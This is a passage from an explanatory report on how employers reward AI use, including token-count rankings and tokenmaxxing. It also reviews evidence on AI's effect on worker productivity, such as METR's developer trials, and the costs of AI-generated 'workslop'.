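| Mimecast | Lets managers factor AI into performance reviews | Company statement |
| Accenture | Requires fluency in AI for promotion | Company statement |
| Omnisend | Gives standout AI users raises of 2 to 4 per cent | Company statement |
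| Brex | Has paid over 225 one-off bonuses for AI projects, from $150 to several thousand dollars | Trade press |
| Shoosmiths | Set up a £1 million bonus pool for reaching targets for the use of Microsoft Copilot | Trade press |
| IBM | Gives points for trying out AI, which staff can exchange for goods or concert tickets | Trade press |
| Salesforce | Sets a minimum that engineers should spend on AI tools | Press report of an engineer's account |

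Most penalties in these schemes are indirect, such as a missed promotion or a worse review for a worker who avoids AI. Some employers also punish careless use. Tangermann describes a chief executive in tech recruiting who banned AI-generated messages between staff after employees flooded her with them, and another who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. So the same way of using AI could help the analyst at one company and get her into trouble at another.

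Workplace Intelligence, a research firm, found that AI "super users" were three times as likely to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year, according to Fortune. But much of that gap could exist because workers who were already likely to advance were also more likely to become super users.

### How token counts became a target

Tokens are the fragments of words that an LLM reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. An employer can therefore easily count the tokens each employee uses, whereas someone has to read a report to decide whether it is any good. In early 2026, several large technology companies were letting staff see one another's counts, and employees began using more tokens to look productive, a practice called tokenmaxxing.

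An employee at Meta used company data to build a ranking called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. According to the news site The Information, which Orosz quotes, the ranking covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who could earn titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. At Anthropic's list prices, this would have cost $900 million, more than $10,000 per employee. Orosz assumes that Meta gets a discount but thinks the bill could still have exceeded $100 million.

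Meta engineers told Orosz that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. The engineers also blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the usage itself, because records of staff working with AI could help train its next coding model. That is a guess, but Meta later recorded its employees' screens and keystrokes for a similar purpose.

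Microsoft has ranked employees by their AI use since January, and Orosz found that those near the top included vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings and rarely write code. A fairly new engineer there admitted to inflating their numbers to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes that nobody intended to use, and gave it work that would have been quicker to do by hand.

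Engineers at Salesforce have a widget on their computers that compares their spending on coding tools with the expected minimum, which in April was $100 for one tool and $70 for another. They can also look up what any colleague spends, and many aim for slightly more than the average. Each engineer who does this raises the average, so the target keeps rising. If they all aimed for 10 per cent above the previous month's average, spending would triple in a year.

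Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking, the Financial Times reported in May. Amazon had told them that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*).

Both Roytburg and Conaway explain this behaviour by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Suppose an analyst uses 4 million tokens a month and her colleague uses 1 million. If nobody is counting, she probably does more with AI. Once their manager starts to rank them, he can leave an agent summarising old files all weekend and reach 5 million. He now ranks above her, though his work is no better. People with little real use for AI start lowest in the ranking, so they have the strongest reason to cheat,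 and the manager can soon learn almost nothing from it.

Judging workers by how many tokens they use repeats an old mistake. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, quotes the analyst Jake Paul, who compares it with IBM's practice of judging engineers by how many lines of code they wrote, which led to bloated software.

Token rankings still have some benefits. According to Conaway, about 30 per cent of developers in a DORA study had little or no trust in AI's output, and a ranking gives sceptics a reason to try it. It can also help a company find its best users and ask them to teach others. But Conaway thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, partly because of reports that some developers keep their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of their colleagues.

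Meta took its ranking down within about a day of The Information's story, but Bosworth, its chief technology officer, has defended heavy spending. He told Forbes that his best engineer spends the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. If that is accurate, the tokens are a bargain, since they only roughly double what the engineer costs. But the engineer was already the best on the team, so this is weak evidence of what everyone else would do with the same budget.

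By June Amazon had also shut down its ranking, according to reports that SHRM cites. Shopify, which had one of the earliest rankings, kept the numbers but changed how it used them. It renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard", and it cuts off an employee's access when spending suddenly jumps, in case an agent has run out of control. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talks to the people who spend the most to find out what they are doing, which would expose pointless use.

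### Pressure to look like an AI user

Workers also overstate to their bosses how much AI has helped them, and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down, according to Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (November 2026). In a survey of 1,000 US workers by the workforce analytics company Visier, 48 per cent admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45 per cent felt under pressure to use AI tools (McEachran, *Faking it*, 2026). Visier's head of research thinks people are more likely to exaggerate when their employer requires AI use, or when they believe it affects their reviews.

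Outright bluffing may be getting rarer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports a WalkMe survey in which the share of US workers who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 to 28.3 per cent in a year. WalkMe's chief executive suspects that workers have become overconfident instead of more skilled. Pretending in a meeting is narrower than exaggerating to anyone at work, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

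Junior staff seem to face the most pressure to use AI. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45 per cent of entry-level and early-career staff reported such pressure. Yet 35 per cent of the workers in the SurveyMonkey poll thought that junior staff should not be allowed to use AI at all. A new graduate at the insurer might therefore have a manager who expects AI use and a teammate who disapproves of it.

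Executives may also expect too much of AI because of their own experience. In a survey by the company Section, summarised by the CHRO Association, nearly 80 per cent of top executives believed AI saved them at least four hours a week, while 40 per cent of employees said it saved them no time.

An analyst who exaggerates to satisfy such an executive takes a risk. If she says that AI saves her ten hours a week, she may get a good review, but she has also implied that her employer needs ten fewer hours of her time. An employer who believes several such claims might cut a job that AI can't do.

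Other workers have a reason to hide the time AI saves them, because their manager may respond to higher output by raising everyone's targets. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Visier's survey, 13 per cent of workers named higher performance expectations among their top concerns about AI, and 24 per cent named losing their jobs. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told Platformer that for people worried about their jobs, the upside of AI is "murky" and the risks are clear. In another WalkMe survey, of more than 3,700 executives and employees worldwide, 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, according to Fortune.

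The analyst could respond to both pressures by inflating her token count and keeping quiet about her free afternoon. Her manager would then overestimate how much she uses AI and underestimate how much time it saves her.

### Paying for use, time saved or results

What an employer learns depends on what it pays for. Paying for use, as Shoosmiths does with its Copilot targets, is cheap to administer and may get reluctant people started. Paul suggests treating use only as a question of adoption, separate from performance. Once use affects pay, he says, performative work becomes "the rational employee response".

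Time saved is closer to what the employer wants, but usually only the worker knows how much time was saved. The insurer also gains nothing if the analyst spends that time on something useless. Omnisend counts both time saved and results.

Results are harder to fake, and the insurer already records many of them, such as how many claims an analyst settles and how many customers complain. It doesn't need to know whether AI helped. But results can take months to appear and often depend on several people. An employer may also want evidence that AI improves results before it pays anyone for using it, as the agency Coalition Technologies did, according to Human Resources Director's *Before rewarding AI use, this company had to prove it worked first* (2026).

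Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice-president of AI acceleration, told Stoller that the company looks at "the value they create and how they rethink the work itself" when it assesses employees. It gives no credit for using AI or for time saved. It ties bonuses partly to company-wide targets. Employees don't have to use AI to meet them, but Seamans thinks the targets are almost out of reach without it. He estimates that handing out AI tools alone improves results by 10 to 15 per cent, and that the large gains come from reorganising the work.

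Company-wide targets are hard to game, but they also give each worker little reason to try harder. If a firm of 1,000 people shares a tenth of any extra profit equally among them, an analyst who adds $15,000 to profit raises her own bonus by $1.50. Any large reward would have to come through her own performance review.

Mimecast also still considers AI use in its reviews. About half of its employees have set themselves AI goals, such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents, and higher certificates unlock larger token allowances. AI agents send managers regular reports on how much each employee uses AI and how efficiently they use tokens. People who don't adopt what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. Amazon's staff doubted a much plainer promise that their token counts wouldn't be held against them, and a Mimecast employee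 with low numbers in those reports has at least as much reason to worry.

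## How much more people produce with AI

Employers can only reward extra output, or cut jobs because of it, if AI users produce more. The claims analyst's manager may never notice if an LLM adds 3 per cent to her output, but if it doubles her output, the insurer has to rethink how many analysts it needs and what the good ones are worth. Estimates range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a tripling of speed. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and how good the AI was at the time.

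### Writing, customer support and email

The two best-known early experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. This group took about 40 per cent less time than the others, and graders scored their work about 18 per cent higher. The weaker writers gained the most.

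The tasks took about half an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular company, so they resemble only the easier parts of the analyst's report.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff at a software company. The company gave them a tool, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during customer chats. It introduced the tool gradually in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare staff who already had it with staff who were still waiting for it, 5,172 people in all. Those with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The gain was about twice as large for novices and weaker staff, while the most experienced people sped up only slightly and the quality of their work fell a little. The economists think the tool passed on the habits of the best staff, because it had learned from their conversations. That is good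 for beginners but less good for experts whose pay depends on knowing things that beginners don't.

The largest trial of AI in ordinary office software is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft. They randomly gave half of about 7,100 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts emails and documents and summarises meetings. Over six months, regular users spent a few hours less on email each week and finished documents somewhat faster. Their time in meetings, which they couldn't cut on their own as they could email, did not change.

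In the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, productivity rose by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled settings and by 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces. Gains were generally smaller when economists observed what happened after firms introduced AI tools, without running an experiment. Novices gained most on simple tasks, but the results are mixed on who gains more on complex ones.

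### Coding assistants

Researchers have tested software developers more than any other group. In 2022, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server. Those with GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types, finished 56 per cent faster. Paradis and colleagues later measured a 21 per cent speed-up in a trial at Google. Cui and colleagues combined three field trials of nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with Copilot completed about 26 per cent more tasks.

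Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to results like these in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. First, a basic web server is unlike most software work, and programs of that kind probably appear many times in an LLM's training data. Second, the field trials used real work but counted things that can rise without anyone producing more. A developer with an AI tool might write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into three.

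### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

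Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers, in effect, toss a coin for each job. The developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 jobs and none on the other 110. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available from February to June 2025. The measure was

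$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative $S$ means that AI saves time. After adjusting for how hard each job was, the researchers got +0.19, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it.

The developers had expected the task to take 76 minutes with AI. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. The forecasts METR collected from economists and machine-learning researchers were even less accurate, at 61 and 62 minutes.

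The screen recordings help to explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows where the fix belongs, and a model can't read much of what they know because it has never been written down.

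The study had only 16 developers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from a 2 per cent slowdown to a 39 per cent one. Lack of practice with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the 44 per cent of developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the rest. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the finding to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they expect AI to help more. The models are also long out of date. The finding about perception has probably aged better, because it concerns how people judge their own speed.

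### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI allowed, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6 per cent time saving across the sample.

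METR itself considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. The trial requires developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more and more of them refuse to take part. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 10 per cent. The other two take 20 hours each by hand, and an agent does them in 2 hours each. If he submits only the first eight, the experiment measures a saving of 10 per cent. All ten would take him 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a saving of 67 per cent.

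But the 67 per cent may be too high, since without an agent he might never have spent 20 hours on either job. The jobs may have been worth doing only because the agent made them quicker.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some developers who would otherwise have put up with working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR is redesigning the study. One option is to assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but would make the setting artificial again, as it was in the early trials.

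The trials outside software are even older. METR (2026) noted in May that most of the relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier, before agents could do much on their own. An insurer therefore has no such trial to show how a late-2026 agent would affect its claims department.

### Lines of code, finished tasks and value

Companies that build AI publish much bigger numbers about their own staff. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, according to a company post analysed by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to the same securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

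Insurers should not expect their staff to become 45 times as productive. Lines of code measure how much text a team adds to its software, finished tasks measure how many pieces of work it completes, and value is what the work is worth to the firm. For the analyst, the equivalents are the length of her reports, the number of reports, and the money the insurer saves because someone read them. An LLM can triple the length of a report in seconds without saving the insurer any more money.

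Lines of code are the measure of output that AI inflates most easily. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. The number of finished tasks is a better measure, but it can be inflated too, because people with agents also take on tasks that barely matter. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check.

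Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code would mean for a researcher's whole output, using a standard economic formula. Suppose a researcher's output $Y$ depends on code $q_c$ and on everything else $q_o$, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and that coding took a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time before AI:

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta} \times q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

If the amount of code grows by a factor of $M$ and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of $M^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the share of time spent on coding. If that share is half, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times the output.

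That answer assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, which is the middle of the range from the 2025 trial, the real rise in code is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping more with trivial code than with important code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. His best guess is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree. Counting help with work other than coding, which he leaves out, would raise the figure.

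Applying the same formula to the 45-fold rise gives a gain of 6.7 times. Nothing else outsiders know about Anthropic supports a figure that high. Staff surveyed in March 2026 gave a median estimate of four times their normal output, but in April the company said the effect on its overall pace was well short of a doubling. Both can be true, because AI research also needs computing power. Still, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research is suspicious of the fourfold figure and would prefer that a third party question staff, managers and leaders. METR (2026) similarly criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its size and the framing of its questions.

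### How fast Anthropic is moving

Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR reviewed internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, its computing power and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

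The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released, because someone who saw only the public ones could mistake the change for a single jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors.

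This is the most impressive result from late 2026 on what AI does for a worker, but its setting is unusual. Anthropic's engineers have early access to the strongest models, can spend heavily on running them, and do work that AI handles especially well. Even with these advantages, they produced 45 times the code while progress was only about twice as fast. METR measured the pace of the company's research, which also depends on computing power and on decisions about what to try, so dividing it by the number of staff wouldn't show how much one engineer gained.

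### Firms and countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to output per worker over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29 per cent, equivalent to less than a minute and a half of an eight-hour day, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), NBER's summary of the paper.

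The executives expect larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4 per cent across the four countries and 2.3 per cent in the United States, where employees expect 0.9 per cent. All of these figures are opinions. According to Fortune (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 750 executives and found that they perceived larger gains than its researchers could measure from figures such as revenue. The researchers attributed the difference to output that has yet to arrive.

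For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, how much workers now produced if their output before AI was 100. People who had used AI in the past week spent 3.8 per cent less time working, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20 per cent.

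The time workers saved with AI was almost unrelated to how much they produced. The correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the saved time as slack in the working day.

This may be partly an artefact, because people are bad at estimating both quantities, and errors in each push the correlation towards zero. But if it is right, it explains why employers see so little gain. A worker who does the same job in 3.8 per cent less time is about 4 per cent more productive for each hour worked, but the employer still pays for 40 hours and gets the same output, so its accounts show no gain.

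National figures are even harder to interpret. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995 to 2004 boom, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). It grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in that quarter alone was much faster, but such figures are unstable. The first estimate was an annual rate of 3.6 per cent (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), and a month later the official figure was 4.9 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026).

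Economists disagree about whether AI has anything to do with the rise in US output per hour. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, thinks the productivity take-off has begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder, and according to CSIS, the boom disappears after adjusting for that.

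Total factor productivity, which measures how well an economy uses its workers, machines and buildings, has grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Fortune likens the gap between this measure and output per hour to the start of the internet boom, but CSIS finds that today's data look nothing like that period.

National figures can't yet settle how much more people produce with AI, as a rough calculation shows. Harvard University's tracker estimates that people use generative AI in 5.3 per cent of work hours. If people got 25 per cent more done in those hours, and used the time saved for equally useful work, total output would be about 1.3 per cent higher. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in figures that can change by more than a point between one estimate and the next.

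### Why large gains on tasks become small gains for firms

Most of the gap is arithmetic. If a task takes up a share $s$ of someone's working time and AI cuts that task's time by a share $r$, the worker saves

$$\text{share of working time saved} = s \times r$$

The analyst's report takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week, and an LLM cuts it to half an hour. This saves 87.5 per cent of the time she spends on the report and 8.75 per cent of her week. A perfect model that needed no correcting would save her only 10 per cent of the week. She can gain more only by handing over other tasks.

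Workers then spend some of the saved time checking AI's output. The developers in METR's first trial spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what AI produced. In the Korean survey, a small number of tasks took longer with AI, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or dealing with customer complaints. When nobody catches a mistake, it takes up time later, and usually someone else has to deal with it.

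The time savings that remain may not help the firm deliver its product or service any faster. If the analyst finishes her paperwork on a claim two days early but the repair shop still takes three weeks to send its invoice, the customer still waits three weeks. Speeding up one step helps only until another becomes the slowest, as Meta found with its coding agents, and writing was rarely the slowest step in settling a claim.

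Firms can remove such obstacles only by reorganising, which history suggests is slow. Factories once had a large central engine that drove every machine through a system of belts. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, recalls that the largest gains from electricity came only after manufacturers learned to lay out their factories differently, decades after electric power became available. An insurer that gives every analyst a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its central engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout.

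Brynjolfsson's version of the argument is the J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms pay to retrain people and redesign their work, then climbs when the investment pays off. This is plausible, but weak productivity figures fit it as well as strong ones do. It would be more convincing if firms that had redesigned their work around AI were clearly pulling ahead of firms that had only bought subscriptions.

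### What a manager can see

The analyst's manager still gets one report every Friday. The simplest way to find out how much AI helps the analyst is to ask her, but her answer is likely to be too high even if she is honest.

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how AI affects the time their work takes comes from METR's first trial, in which developers' estimates for work they had just finished were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and people may easily mistake less effort for less time.

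People also count time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. If the analyst uses an LLM to build a claims dashboard in one hour instead of ten, she may report nine hours saved, even if her manager never asked for a dashboard. METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

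Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before. The respondents were also mostly self-selected, since only about 2 per cent of the people emailed answered. The analyst would have a reason to exaggerate that these respondents lacked if her review depends on looking like a keen AI user.

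METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than workers. A manager has the records of claims and complaints but can't see what the same analyst would have done without AI. People who judge from a distance are also not obviously better at guessing, and the economists METR asked were further off than the developers.

The insurer could copy the software company and give the tool to half of the team first, but modest gains are hard to detect in small teams. Suppose the manager gives an LLM to six of twelve analysts, and analysts' output typically varies by about 20 per cent from one person to the next. Luck alone would then typically produce a difference of about 12 per cent between the two groups, which could hide a real gain of 9 per cent, about what the Friday report could yield. Comparing each analyst with her own record from last year would help, as long as this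 year's claims are no harder. With both methods, the manager will find out if AI has doubled someone's output, but will mostly have to rely on the analyst's own estimate if the gain is under about a fifth.

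## How good AI-assisted work is and what it does to skill

A faster report helps the insurer only if it is still accurate. If the analyst saves three and a half hours but understates the week's losses, her manager would have been better off waiting.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on this question, but it is now dated because it tested GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which employed three of the nine researchers, to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. The "frontier" is the line between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

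Some of the consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, which GPT-4 was good at. Those who used the model completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that scored 40 per cent higher, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Others had to solve a business case by comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes, a task the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0 per cent in one GPT-4 group and 70.6 per cent in the other. Using the model roughly doubled the share of wrong answers, from about 15 to about 35 per cent.

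The researchers chose a case that would mislead the model, so the result doesn't show how often real work would mislead it. More worryingly, many of the consultants accepted the wrong answer even though they had everything they needed to find the right one.

The journal article came out only in March 2026, as Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains, so its results are older than its date suggests. A case designed to make GPT-4 fail would probably not make a model from late 2026 fail. But quality is still uneven. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, even the newest fell short of what it expects from an employee.

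Uneven quality is hard to spot in a demonstration. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, admitted in May that he had been carried away by how well AI wrote in demos. He said a company that needs 1,000 stories for learners may find that 20 per cent are "pure slop" (quoted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). At that rate, a manager who reads five sample stories has about a one in three chance of seeing no bad ones.

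### Workslop and what it costs

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, published a survey about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves colleagues to correct or complete it. It can be a neatly structured email full of broken links, or code that is far more complicated than necessary.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the past month. They said each incident took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes to deal with. The report multiplies their estimates of lost time by their reported salaries to get a cost of $186 a month per employee, and about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

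The two dollar figures fit together only if the $186 applies to the people who received workslop, and not to every employee:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million}$$

The estimate also leaves out the time the sender saved. BetterUp reports that cleaning up took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, most of the 1 hour and 51 minutes moved from one employee to another, and the company lost only the 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent prompting. The net loss would then be nearer $34 a month per recipient than $186. That is a much smaller problem for the company, though the colleague who does the cleaning up still has reason to be angry.

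Recipients in BetterUp's survey usually can't know whether AI wrote what they were sent, so some of what they report may be ordinary bad work. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that people wrote poor memos long before ChatGPT, and the survey has no figure for the time colleagues lost to those. BetterUp also sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2026 with 962 US desk workers, and 38 per cent said they had received workslop. Osmonbekov says the time spent fixing it rose from two hours to 3.4, but the first figure is per incident and the second is per month. If the people in the first survey earned around $50 an hour, their $186 a month in lost time was already about 3.7 hours. The problem has probably changed little in a year.

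More people admitted to sending workslop (52.7 per cent) than reported receiving it. The questions may have covered different periods, or recipients may not notice much of it. The second possibility would be worse for employers, because unnoticed mistakes can affect decisions.

People who do notice take it personally. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9 per cent of about 990 respondents described AI as moving work to the reader instead of removing it. One hated getting AI-generated documents with a request to check them for accuracy, because the sender was in effect "subcontracting the work to ME". In the 2026 workslop survey, 36 per cent of recipients wanted to avoid working with the sender again.

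### How employers reacted in 2026

Some of the chief executives who pushed hardest for AI now complain about the results. Tobias Lütke, whose 2025 memo made AI use a basic expectation at Shopify, was complaining by September 2026 of "slop grenades", emails and code that employees generate, don't read and leave colleagues to review. This fits the survey's finding that sending workslop was more common where the employer encouraged AI use.

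Besides the recruiting company that banned AI-generated internal messages, at least three technology companies have written rules on AI-generated text. *Är du en ”meat proxy”?* (Mats, 2026), a Swedish blog post, cites a September Business Insider report on the three companies. Polarsteps requires employees to be open about using AI and to send only text that reflects their own reasoning. Leapsome expects people to stand behind every word they send. Clay introduced its rules after employees passed on AI text that they turned out not to understand. People in the industry call such employees "meat proxies" because they only pass text from the model to the reader.

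The three rules, as Mats describes them, forbid sending text that the sender hasn't thought about, but none of them forbids using AI. The analyst could follow all three and still have an LLM draft her report.

Joe Procopio, a columnist and AI consultant, told the story of the chief executive who threatened dismissal over unedited ChatGPT text in Inc., without naming the executive. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, Procopio also knows of managers at the opposite extreme, who let an algorithm decide which team members to cut. These are anecdotes, mostly from technology firms, and they can't show how common either kind of manager is. Jeff Hancock of Stanford, one of the researchers behind the term workslop, offers a milder remedy in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck* (MacLellan, 2025). He says teams that are used to criticising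 each other's work see less workslop.

### Why good writing is now weaker evidence of ability

Before LLMs, a clear report was some evidence that its author understood the subject. Suppose half of the insurer's analysts understand claims, and 80 per cent of those who do write clear reports, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. The chance that the author of a clear report understands claims is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. If LLMs let 95 per cent of both groups write clearly, the chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the manager read the report.

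Economists call such evidence a signal. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal works only if it takes less effort for people with the ability than for people without it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on it.

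Before LLMs, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better, roughly from average to better than five in six, raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because they predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer finished the job successfully.

After LLMs spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the people they hired. In April 2023 the hiring site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with that tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

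To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before LLMs, then simulated the same market with no written signal at all:

| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total gain from the market | −4% |
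| Employers' total gain from the market | up by less than 1% |

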